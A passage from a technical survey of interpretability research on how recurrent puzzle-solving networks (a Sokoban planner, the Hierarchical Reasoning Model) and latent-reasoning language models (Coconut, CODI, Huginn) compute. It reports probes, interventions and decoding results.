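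The result bears on whether the network searches. In 2024, the same group found no way to decode a value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several plans and pick the best. The weights show something closer to a comparison, because the network represents competing routes at the same time and keeps the stronger one. But a route's strength depends mainly on whether it connects first. The training reward penalized every step, and the values in the channels don't reflect that penalty.

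### Scaling the weights for a larger board

The network learned on 10 × 10 boards, but its convolutions work on a board of any size. Only the final block requires a fixed size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a small readout that chose the same action as the original 77.9 per cent of the time.

With this change, the network solved the 20 × 20 version of the level with the fork but failed on the 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 versions. It also solved simple zigzag corridors up to 15 squares across but failed on larger ones, however long it ran. It failed because paths in its channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so those from the box and the target never met. If a path kept 90 per cent of its strength with each added square, for example, 35 per cent would remain after 10 squares and 1.5 per cent after 40.

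To stop the fading, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. In the example, this turns 0.9 into 1.08, so a path no longer fades, and the squashing functions keep it from growing without limit. The modified network solved the 40 × 40 level and zigzags up to 25 squares across. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed results show that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop on the 40 × 40 board and values elsewhere changed chaotically.

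This is strong evidence that fading paths caused the failure, but weaker evidence for the exact role of the extension kernels. The scaling also changed many other weights, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. The 21 unlabelled channels remain unexplained, and many of the labelled ones do more than their labels describe. When the researchers predicted each channel's values from object positions and future moves, the correlation averaged 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.48 for combined ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because a linear prediction can't capture rejected plans or paths that are still growing.

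The clean forward and backward patterns are averages over many kernels. Most of the individual kernels shown in the paper don't match these patterns, and many of those are shifted or extended by a square or two.

Some behaviour is also still unexplained. The agent may push one box part of the way, work on another, and then return to the first, and the account doesn't let us predict when it will switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can alter the plan for no apparent reason. The account explains how the network builds and chooses paths for boxes, but it falls well short of a full causal abstraction like the one for the parity network.

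### Why this network was readable

DRC(3,3) has loops, memory, redundant channels and gates that depend on its state, but three things made it easier to explain. Its state is laid out like the board, so an analyst can overlay any channel on the level and see what its values refer to. The network applies the same local operation to every square, so one small kernel describes a rule for the whole board. People also already understood Sokoban well enough to guess which variables a solver would need.

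Even with these advantages, decoding the plan was easier than explaining it. Du and Chung (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form plans, but withheld the paper by Bush and colleagues. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings, and they did best on the probes. They missed that plans grow from both ends, and they struggled to turn their probes into effective interventions. They also had a large hint, because the question mentioned plans.

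### Other networks

Taufeeque and colleagues also found short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels in four more DRC(3,3) networks that started from different random weights. Most of these networks clearly showed the competition pattern too. They used an automatic labelling method that agreed only moderately with their manual labels on the original network, so the results show that the algorithm is broadly the same, but not that it matches in detail.

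For other designs, the evidence comes mostly from probes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a shorter-range plan in DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC networks without repeated ticks, in a Sokoban network with no recurrence, and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent Sokoban networks of different depths with a single pass per move. At the start of a level, probes recovered a less complete plan from a two-layer network than from a four-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and solved almost as many levels. Shallow networks needed to keep their state between moves. With about the same computation per move, one-layer networks solved 96 per cent of test levels with the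 kept state and 5 per cent without it. This fits the idea that a plan can develop across moves as well as within them, although the researchers did not test the decoded plans by changing them. Nobody has read the algorithm from the weights of these other designs, and it could differ from the original network's.

Language models seem to plan less uniformly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced planning in the Qwen-3 models, where features for a word the model will use later influence the words leading up to it. The circuits often had this form, but they were not the same for every task. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for planning in small language models with methods that read or edit the running sum between layers. None of these methods found it, although they worked for recalling facts.

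## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its two coupled modules

The Sokoban network was readable partly because its state is laid out like the board. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku, mazes and similar puzzles, also keeps a separate part of its state for every square. Researchers can read a lot from that state but have had much less success showing that the network uses what they read.

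Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in a 2025 paper of the same name. HRM computes in hidden states and doesn't write out its intermediate steps. After training on about 1,000 puzzles, it solved 55 per cent of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. The language models tested in the paper solved none.

### Two states and a halting rule

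HRM has two modules with the same layout, each a stack of four transformer layers. One updates a fast state, z_L (L for low-level), and the other updates a slow state, z_H (H for high-level). Each state holds 512 numbers per square. At step i:

z_L(i) = f_L( z_L(i−1), z_H(i−1), x )

z_H(i) = f_H( z_H(i−1), z_L(i) ) if i is a multiple of T, and z_H(i−1) otherwise

Here x is the encoded puzzle, and T is the number of fast updates per slow update. In the released models T is 2, and a segment consists of four fast updates and two slow ones. After each segment, an output layer reads an answer from the slow state. A halting layer computes two scores from the same state, one for stopping and one for continuing. HRM stops when the stopping score is higher than the continuing score, or after 16 segments. In training, the target for the stopping score is 1 if the current answer is correct and 0 otherwise.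 The target for the continuing score is the higher of the two scores after the next segment.

Training measures the error after every segment but computes the gradient only through the last update of each state. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that the states have reached a fixed point. Suppose the state is one number with the update z ← λz + θ, where θ is a weight. Its fixed point is θ/(1 − λ), so raising θ by 1 raises the fixed point by 1/(1 − λ). The shortcut includes only the direct effect, which is 1. This is close to the true effect of 1.11 when λ = 0.1, but far from the true effect of 10 when λ = 0.9. The formula doesn't apply if the state never settles.

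### A planner and a worker?

Wang and colleagues claim that the slow module plans while the fast one works out the details. In their account, the fast state settles, the slow state takes in the result, and its update then starts the fast module on a new problem. Their main evidence for different roles is the participation ratio, which measures over how many directions a state varies:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

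Here the λᵢ are the variances along the state's principal directions. The ratio is 3 if three variances are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if only one is non-zero. Over 100 Sudoku puzzles, the ratio was 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. In an untrained network the two were almost equal, at 41 and 42. Training therefore made the modules different, but a state that varies in more directions isn't necessarily a plan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

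Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller relative of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model also from 2025, keeps two states but updates both with the same two-layer network. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) report in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that it reaches 87.4 per cent accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters. Good performance therefore doesn't require separate weights for planning and detail.

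### Which state carries the solution

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the modules' roles by changing one of HRM's two states during a run. They set the state to zero, froze it, or replaced it with the state from another puzzle, the donor. They switched off halting so that HRM ran all 16 segments, numbered 0 to 15. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of Sudoku cells filled correctly (normally about 80 per cent) and the share of maze answers that form a valid path (normally about 93 per cent).

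| Intervention | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Maze, slow state | Maze, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero at the last segment only | −26.0 | loss of 1.0 at most | −38.5 | loss of 4.5 at most |
| Freeze from segment 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Donor state at segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Donor state at the last segment | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

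The donor swaps give the clearest result on Sudoku. A donor's slow state moved the answer towards the donor's puzzle and overwrote some of the given clues, while a donor's fast state had almost no effect. Freezing the slow state from segment 1 lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and freezing it later lowered it less. Moving a later slow state to an earlier point in the same run raised accuracy by up to 0.8 points. These results suggest that the slow state carries the developing solution.

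Zeroing alone would have been misleading, because the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much of the solution was in the state. In the first row, zeroing either state at every segment lowered accuracy by the same 19.3 points, to 62.5 per cent. An ordinary transformer of the same size, which makes a single pass, scored about 62 per cent, so zeroing either state may cancel the benefit of repetition. Zeroing the slow state only at the last segment lowered accuracy more than zeroing it at every segment.

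Mazes gave a different pattern. The share of valid paths rose from 24.7 per cent after the first segment to 88.7 per cent after the second, so freezing either state from segment 4 made little difference. Replacing the fast state with a donor's ruined about half of the paths, but replacing the slow state had little effect until the last segment. The slow state matters at that point partly because the output layer reads only that state. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state carries the intermediate path.

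The fast state strongly influences the path, but it can't be the only place the path is stored. Zeroing it at any one segment lowered performance by at most 4.5 points, so HRM can apparently rebuild what it needs from the slow state and the maze, which is an input to every fast update. A wrong fast state does much more harm than an empty one. A further test could check whether the answer moves towards the donor's path, as it moves towards the donor's solution in Sudoku, or just becomes wrong.

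The modules' roles therefore change with the task, although the design is the same. An analyst who studied only Sudoku and labelled the fast state scratch space would be wrong about mazes.

### One state can be enough

Rodrigues and Kang also trained two recurrent transformers, each with a single state and about as many parameters as HRM. These models solved 51.4 and 48.4 per cent of 500 hard Sudokus, and the better one slightly outperformed HRM. The single-pass transformer never solved more than 0.4 per cent. Most of the performance therefore comes from repetition, and the split into two modules adds little on this task.

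These are the best results from several points in training, measured on the same test puzzles. With more training, the two networks' scores fell to 25.4 and 9.8 per cent. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) also reports that a single-state TRM reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on its training puzzles but only 52 to 57 per cent on new ones. The paper's explanation is that a second state limits overfitting because it changes slowly and with a delay. The benefit of two states may therefore have nothing to do with planning.

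### Information that probes can read

Rodrigues and Kang next trained linear probes on both states. For Sudoku, the probes predicted whether a cell's digit was correct and whether it clashed with another in its row, column or 3 × 3 box. For mazes, they predicted, for example, whether the current answer connected the start to the goal. By the last segment, many of the probes were right about 90 per cent of the time.

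Some of the probe scores are close to what a constant answer would achieve. HRM fills about 80 per cent of Sudoku cells correctly by then, so always answering "correct" would score about 80, and the probe scored 82.5 on the slow state. About 93 per cent of final maze paths are valid, and the validity probes scored 95.7 on the slow state and 92.1 on the fast one. The results after the first segment are better evidence, because the slow-state probe scored 84.6 when always answering "invalid" would have scored about 75. Probes also read the digit in a cell from the slow state with 98.9 per cent accuracy, but high accuracy is expected there because the output layer is itself a linear readout of that state.

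To test whether HRM uses this information, they removed each probe's direction w, a vector of length one, from the state:

z ← z − (z · w) w

On Sudoku and mazes, removing the directions found by the probes changed the answers little, about as much as removing random directions did. A random direction holds on average only 1/512 of the squared length of a 512-number state, so removing a direction that HRM relied on should easily have had a larger effect. The probes found directions that predict clashes, but HRM's answers hardly depended on any one of them.

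### Fifty features against fifty random ones

Another way to find what matters in HRM's states is to train a sparse autoencoder on them. Rodrigues and Kang trained one with 2,048 features, set the 50 most active to zero, and compared the result with zeroing 50 random features. They did this on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids.

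| Task | Top 50 features | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With 16 features, removing the top ones did slightly more damage on Sudoku, 3.1 points against 2.1, but that difference disappeared with larger sets. To test whether the gradient shortcut was the cause, Rodrigues and Kang trained one HRM with the shortcut and another with full gradients within each segment. Removing features from the second network did far more damage, but the two sets were still indistinguishable, at 29.64 and 29.63 points.

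They conclude that the computation is spread across the state and that no small set of features controls it. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. In their main Sudoku dictionary, 704 features never fired and another 1,095 fired less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If the random 50 came from the whole dictionary, about 44 of them would have been almost always inactive, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. Yet zeroing the random sets did as much damage as zeroing the most active features.

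The damage probably comes mostly from the autoencoder. Each test replaces the real state with an imperfect reconstruction, and the reported losses are relative to the untouched network, so the losses for both sets include the same reconstruction error. This would also explain why removing 32 features caused a loss of 12 points while removing 50 caused a loss of less than 4, and why the two figures in the full-gradient network agree to a hundredth of a point. Running HRM on the reconstruction with no features removed would measure this error directly. Without that test, the comparison is weak evidence about how the computation is distributed.

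### Redundancy, distributed storage or the wrong features

The negative result for probes doesn't depend on reconstruction, and it has at least three possible explanations.

HRM may store the same information more than once. Clashes were about equally readable from both states, so removing a direction from one may leave a usable copy in the other. The puzzle also enters every fast update, so later updates may recompute what an analyst has erased. To test this, one could remove the information from both states at every update.

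The information may also be spread over many directions, each of which matters slightly. One could then keep training new linear probes and removing their directions until no probe can recover the variable, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. If accuracy stayed high, HRM would probably not need that variable in linear form.

Alternatively, the probes may test for the wrong things. HRM may compute something that happens to predict the properties people find natural to ask about, such as whether a row contains a clash, without computing those properties themselves. The directions for row, column and box clashes were almost parallel, with a cosine of about 0.95, which suggests that the probes detect one general sign of trouble rather than three separate rules. In mazes, some probes with accuracies around 80 per cent found almost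 unrelated directions when Rodrigues and Kang repeated the training, so there is little reason to expect any one of these directions to have a special role. The features have a related problem, because they were ranked by how active they were rather than by how much they affected the answer.

The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. Redundancy between the two states seems the most plausible for Sudoku clashes, since the clashes can be read from either state and HRM can recompute them. For mazes, the unstable directions make the wrong features a more likely explanation. Reading a variable at 90 per cent accuracy tells us very little about whether HRM uses it. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing the box-movement channels redirected the boxes most of the time.

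### False fixed points

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's whole state from segment to segment instead of studying its two modules separately. They first gave it Sudokus with only one row or one cell left to fill. HRM often found the answer and then changed it, and it kept a stable correct answer on only about 75 per cent of these puzzles. Sometimes it failed at every segment on a puzzle with a single blank cell.

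They attribute HRM's failures on simple puzzles to its training puzzles, which were all very hard and so gave it little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. Adding easier copies of those puzzles, with some of the blanks filled in, eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. HRM therefore has to learn the fixed point that its training shortcut assumes, and the original training didn't teach it reliably.

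On hard puzzles, they found that the average error fell smoothly over the segments, while the error on a single puzzle usually didn't. It dropped quickly to a moderate level, stayed there for many segments, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never did. Ren and Liu describe four kinds of run:

- The state reaches the solution within a few segments.
- It lingers near a wrong answer and then jumps to the solution.
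- It wanders or oscillates without success.
- It settles at a wrong answer.

In one example of the second kind, Ren and Liu started HRM from many points on a two-dimensional slice through its states. From points near the correct answer, HRM moved to that answer, and from points near a wrong answer, it moved to the wrong one. They then scored each answer by counting repeated digits in every row, column and box. Changing one 3 in a finished Sudoku to a 5, for example, gives a score of 3, because the row, column and box each now contain an extra 5. The wrong answer scored lower than the points around it, so small changes made it worse, although a large enough change led to the solution. Ren and Liu don't claim that HRM minimises this score.

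They describe the model as guessing, because its answer depends on which fixed point it reaches first, so they gave it more attempts. Relabelling the digits of a Sudoku leaves the puzzle logically the same, so they had HRM solve nine relabelled versions and took a vote, which raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Adding ten versions of the network saved at different points in training, and including easier puzzles in the training data, raised it to 96.9 per cent.

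The benefit from relabelling doesn't rule out systematic search. A conventional program that tries digits in order and backtracks after a mistake will also be fast on one labelling and slow on another. With a time limit, it would solve some versions and not others, so running several would help. To tell whether HRM is searching this way, we need to know whether it fails because it is stuck at a wrong answer or because it has run out of time.

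### Stuck or unfinished

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for TRM in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* by running two TRMs for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. On 1,000 hard Sudokus, the share solved at some point rose from 59.2 to 87.5 per cent in one network and from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent in the other, so more than two thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished computations. In the first network, half of the late solutions took more than 60 steps. Once it had found a solution, it almost always kept it, and its state nearly stopped changing. On the puzzles that stayed unsolved, its state was still changing substantially at step 512, which one wouldn't expect if it were stuck at a stable wrong answer.

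*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reported that failed TRM runs level off at stable wrong answers, and that adding noise to the starting state helps them escape. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) later found similar traps on several kinds of puzzle, and that adding noise at every step let runs escape them. But an answer can stay equally wrong while the state behind it keeps changing, so a short run isn't enough to tell whether a trap is permanent or just takes a long time to escape.

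In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. In several trained looped models, they found that slow runs lingered near saddle points, which a state can still leave along some directions. The answers there were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with a few repeated digits. In a small model they followed through training, wrong answers began as stable fixed points. When the model learned to solve the problems, those points became unstable, though they could still delay a run for a long time.

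Ren and Liu's false fixed points may also be saddles. For Sudoku, the slow state alone has 81 × 512 = 41,472 numbers, so a two-dimensional slice could easily miss the direction that leads away from the point. Rodrigues and Kang also found that HRM's failed Sudoku runs kept oscillating while its solved runs settled. But nobody has shown that HRM itself escapes these points when given hundreds of extra segments, and its training differs from TRM's. Looped language models also have fixed points, although *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that some of their states circle or drift instead.

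Training a network to make correct answers stable seems to help. Es'kin and Smorkalov added penalties that push the state towards a stable equilibrium and reached 93.7 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters. *Solve the Loop* (2026) treated the loop explicitly as a fixed-point problem and reached 91.4 per cent with 27 million parameters. *Equilibrium Reasoners* reports that more computation helps most when it brings the state closer to convergence. These results support the idea that convergence matters, though the networks also differ from HRM in other ways.

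### How far a change spreads

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested a natural reading of the original claim, that a planning state should deal with the whole board at once. They added noise to the state at one square and measured the share of the resulting change that stayed nearby:

locality = change within the neighbourhood / change over the whole puzzle

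The neighbourhood was the adjacent path squares in a maze and the 3 × 3 box in Sudoku. For changes to HRM's slow state, the share of the effect that fell inside the neighbourhood was 0.373 in mazes and 0.374 in Sudoku, compared with 0.026 and 0.111 if the effect were spread evenly. The fast state's share for Sudoku was almost the same, at 0.371. The slow state's effect is therefore much more concentrated on nearby squares than an even spread would be, but over 60 per cent of it still falls outside the neighbourhood. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that a module handles the whole plan at once.

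Miyanishi and Morimura argue that repeated updates gradually build these local effects into a solution for the whole puzzle. TRM gives the clearest support. In mazes, 58 per cent of a change stayed nearby within one cycle. Across cycles, only 4 per cent of the effect on the slow state stayed nearby, which is close to an even spread. Sudoku showed no such spreading, with figures of 19 and 21 per cent. The Sudoku measure also ignores rows and columns, although they constrain a cell just as much as its box does. The evidence that local effects build up is therefore good for mazes but weak for Sudoku, which provides most of the evidence for guessing.

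### Whether the three accounts fit together

Rodrigues and Kang describe a solution that HRM refines step by step, while Ren and Liu describe long waits and sudden jumps. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the evidence for steady refinement comes from averages over many puzzles. Suppose each of ten puzzles jumps from 60 to 100 per cent of cells correct, one puzzle per step. The average then rises by 4 points per step, although no puzzle improves steadily. Freezing the slow state at different times would give an equally smooth average curve. The donor swaps still show where the solution is, but the averages are not evidence that any one solution develops gradually.

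Local effects and sudden jumps may occur at different stages of a run. Miyanishi and Morimura chose an early point, when the states change most and a rough answer appears. The final jump in a hard Sudoku often comes much later. In one of the TRMs Krishna and colleagues studied, the slow state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step for 99.3 per cent of the late solutions. Small local changes that build up steadily wouldn't by themselves produce such a large reorganisation, but they could trigger one, as a single forced digit in Sudoku can settle many others.

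Repeating the noise test just before and during the jump would show which of these happens. If one newly settled cell causes the rest to settle, a disturbance there should spread along the row, column and box that contain it. If the whole state moves towards a different answer at once, disturbing any one cell should matter much less. The three accounts are compatible so far, largely because they describe different things: where the solution is, how the state moves, and how far a change spreads. None of them explains how HRM computes that a particular cell should contain a 7.

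## Language models that reason in hidden states

Language models have a built-in way to translate hidden states into something people can read, because their last step turns a hidden state into a word. This makes it easier to look for individual steps of reasoning inside them than inside the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose hidden states have no such translation.

Most current models work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and using that text as input when they continue. Latent reasoning keeps some or all of these steps in hidden states. It needs fewer generated words, and a vector can hold more than a single word can, but nobody can read the hidden steps without decoding them first.

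### Two designs

An ordinary language model uses its final hidden state to score every word in its vocabulary, picks one word, and takes that word's vector as its next input. Coconut and CODI skip the choice of word and feed the hidden state itself back in. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write this as

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ),  eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

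Here x is the question, F is the transformer, h is its final hidden state, and e is the next input. In Coconut, g returns its input unchanged, and in CODI it is a small two-layer network. After a fixed number of hidden steps, usually five or six, the model switches back to words and gives its answer.

Coconut and CODI both train models on written solutions. Coconut starts with ordinary written reasoning and replaces it with hidden steps in stages. CODI trains a model that reasons in writing alongside one that reasons in hidden states, and pushes their hidden states to match at one key word.

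Looped language models do their extra computation before each word, by running the same block of layers several times:

s(r+1) = f( s(r), p )

Here s(r) is the state after r passes and p is the encoded prompt. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, uses two opening layers to produce p, loops a block of four layers starting from a random state, and uses two closing layers to choose the next word. Retrofitted Llama is an existing Llama model to which researchers added a loop of this kind. Ouro uses the prompt as its starting state and has no separate p, so after the first pass the prompt remains only in s.

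Each hidden step in Coconut has its own position in the sequence, so its keys and values stay in the key-value cache, where later steps can attend to them. A looped model instead replaces the state at the same position on every pass. The looped model can also write out its reasoning, with hidden passes before every word.

### Reading a hidden state as words

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, applies the model's output step to a hidden state that the model did not use to produce a word. Each word has an output vector, and the word's score is the dot product of that vector with the normalised hidden state. If the normalised state is (2, 1) and the output vectors for "30", "40" and "plus" are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the scores are 6, 3 and 3, so the state reads as "30", the word with the highest score.

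Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used this method on Coconut and CODI models with 124 million and about 1 billion parameters. In one problem, a woman takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, which takes 10 × 3 + 5 × 8 = 70 minutes. The table shows the readings from the smaller Coconut model's hidden states, in order.

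| Hidden state | Numbers from the solution ranked in the top three | Step they match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 | Inputs to 10 × 3 |
| 2 | 30 | Result of 10 × 3 |
| 3 | None | None |
| 4 | 5 and 8 | Inputs to 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40 | Result of 5 × 8 |
| 6 | 30 | Input to 30 + 40 |
| 7 | 70 | Final answer |

The results 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first in their states. Few examples are this clear, and the method can show only single words or numbers. In another problem, it showed only "30" for a state that probably stood for 30 per cent.

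### Whether the hidden steps are needed

A decoded step explains an answer only if the model uses it, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their hidden steps. They ended the hidden reasoning early and recorded when the answer stopped changing. Two of their tasks, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, test logic with rules about invented categories, such as "every yerpus is a jelpus". On these, Coconut almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps as with six. CODI needed at most 4 per cent of its steps on average, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 per cent of theirs.

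Coconut had seemed to benefit from hidden reasoning because its small version scored 98 per cent on ProsQA, while a model trained to answer immediately scored 76. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by training each model to answer in three ways: immediately, after hidden steps, or after written steps. All three modes therefore had the same training data. The small Coconut model then scored 94.2 per cent both with and without hidden steps, so the original advantage probably came from training on written solutions.

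This counts against an earlier suggestion by Coconut's developers that it was searching many routes in parallel. The developers had found several candidate answers in its early hidden states, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading candidate after the first step was already the final answer. They also cite a study in which models trained from scratch did search in parallel on ProsQA, so their objection applies to existing language models that later learned to use hidden steps.

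When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each hidden state with its average over many problems, accuracy fell by 5.8 to 31.5 percentage points on school arithmetic but changed by at most 0.2 on the logic tasks. A model can depend on hidden steps, though, without gaining much accuracy from them. In the models that could answer in all three ways, hidden steps improved arithmetic accuracy by at most 5.9 points over immediate answers, and slightly reduced it in two of the four models. A model trained only to answer after six hidden steps may depend on them partly because it never learned to answer without them.

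### How often the expected solution appears

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions by working backward from the answer. At each step, the search looks for inputs among the ten highest-scoring words at earlier positions and the numbers in the question. It found a known solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model, and in 24 to 36 per cent of wrong ones. It found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2 to 8 per cent of the time.

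Part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from the search itself, which fails immediately if the correct answer isn't among the top ten words at the end. The correct answer is always among them when the model is right, but was there only 47 to 56 per cent of the time when the model was wrong. Among the wrong answers that passed this check, the search must have found the solution in 43 to 77 per cent of cases. Borrowed solutions probably often fail the same check, because they usually end in a different number. This weakens the evidence that a readable solution indicates a correct answer, but the results still show that intermediate values are often readable.

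The result also depends on what counts as an input. When the numbers from the question were not counted, the small Coconut model's rate fell from 93 to 65 per cent, and the other models' rates fell to between 8 and 17 per cent. Those models mostly store results, not the numbers that went into them. Longer solutions were also harder to find. The small Coconut model's rate fell from 99 per cent for two-step solutions to 38 per cent for five-step ones.

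A second method works without a known solution. It guesses which calculation produced a decoded number, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the decoded number changes to match. In one problem about medals, a hidden state decoded to 17, which could have come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The first calculation passed all three checks and the second passed only one. When the small Coconut model answered correctly, this method verified a full solution 67 per cent of the time if every step had to pass all three checks, and 93 per cent if each step had to pass only one. The rates for the larger Coconut model were up to 49 percentage points lower.

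Changing the question shows what affects a hidden state, but not whether the model uses that state to produce its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that the solutions they decoded may not be the ones the models use. But they cite one study of CODI in which Cywiński and colleagues used activation patching and found that the model needed the intermediate results in its hidden states.

### Placeholders and skipped steps

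In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) called Coconut's hidden steps uninterpretable placeholders. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use five hidden steps, then swapped the steps between unrelated multiple-choice questions. This changed 8 to 23 per cent of the answers and hardly affected accuracy. Swapping written reasoning changed 53 to 75 per cent of the answers and lowered one model's accuracy from 70.5 to 23.7 per cent.

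These models had learned their hidden steps on PrOntoQA, one of the tasks for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the steps unnecessary. The test questions came from MMLU, a general exam that often tests factual recall rather than calculation. The study therefore shows that models can ignore hidden steps, but it provides little evidence about models that learned to use them for arithmetic.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one hidden step at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI and measured how much each change affected the answer the model would give if it stopped at a later step. Steps in written reasoning mostly influenced the next step, while hidden steps often directly influenced steps several places later. In Coconut, early steps often directly influenced the last one.

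This is consistent with the decoded solutions. In the crossword problem, the model needs 30 for the final sum but not to calculate 40, so 30 should influence the end more than the middle. But the same problems produced a chain when models solved them in writing, so the structure of the problems can't be the whole explanation.

Aswal and colleagues tested whether the decoded patterns come from feeding hidden states back. They trained a version of Coconut through the same stages but gave every hidden step a fixed learned vector as input instead of the previous hidden state. On ProsQA, this version showed the same pattern that researchers had interpreted as a parallel search. On arithmetic, its hidden states matched the expected intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Decoding a 30 and then a 40 is therefore not evidence that the model passed its results from one hidden step to the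 next.

They also removed all the hidden steps and, in a separate test, patched them from one problem into another. Patching all the steps at once strongly restored Coconut's and CODI's original arithmetic answers but had no effect on ProsQA. The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

| Study | Task | Change to the hidden steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Logic | Replace all with averages | Accuracy changes by at most 0.2 points |
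| Aswal and colleagues | Logic | Remove all | Coconut loses 0.2 points, CODI none |
| Zhang and colleagues | General exam | Exchange between questions | Accuracy falls by at most 3.4 points |
| Li and colleagues | Common sense | Set one to zero | Mostly under 10% of answers change |
| Li and colleagues | Arithmetic | Set one to zero | 10–20% of answers or more change in several models |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Arithmetic | Replace all with averages | Accuracy falls by 5.8 to 31.5 points |
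| Aswal and colleagues | Arithmetic | Remove all | Coconut loses 28.0 points, CODI 16.2 |

Whether hidden steps matter depends mostly on the task, but also on training. Aswal and colleagues trained another Coconut variant with its training stages partly mixed up, and it scored 39.1 per cent on arithmetic without its hidden steps and 30.8 per cent with them. Some of those stages contain written reasoning, so the model may have gone back to writing out its reasoning when the hidden steps were removed.

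### What Huginn's loops show

In looped models, the same method gives much less consistent readings. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer without showing its work. They decoded the state after every layer on all 16 passes, using both vocabulary projection and the coda lens, which first sends the state through Huginn's two closing layers.

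The two decoders often disagreed about the same state. After the fourth layer of the loop, vocabulary projection gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, vocabulary projection gave numbers and the coda lens gave words such as "clarification". An analyst who used only one decoder at one layer could have concluded either that Huginn was calculating or that its states were meaningless.

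Lu and colleagues then chose the layer that worked best for each decoder and tracked the ranks of the intermediate result and the final answer. For 2 × 3 + 1, a hidden chain of thought should raise the rank of 6 first and 7 later. Over 67 such problems that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final answer ahead from the start. In most examples, the intermediate result overtook the final answer at around the sixth pass, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why.

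Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, and Huginn's accuracy on school maths problems supports this. Without written reasoning, its accuracy rose only from 3.1 per cent with 4 passes to 4.9 per cent with 32, and further passes didn't help. With written reasoning, it was at least 24.9 per cent. But the tracking test could easily miss a chain. A sum with one intermediate result may need only a pass or two, and the intermediate result may be stored in a direction that neither decoder reads. They did not intervene on the states, and they suggest activation patching as a next step.

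### A fixed point for every layer

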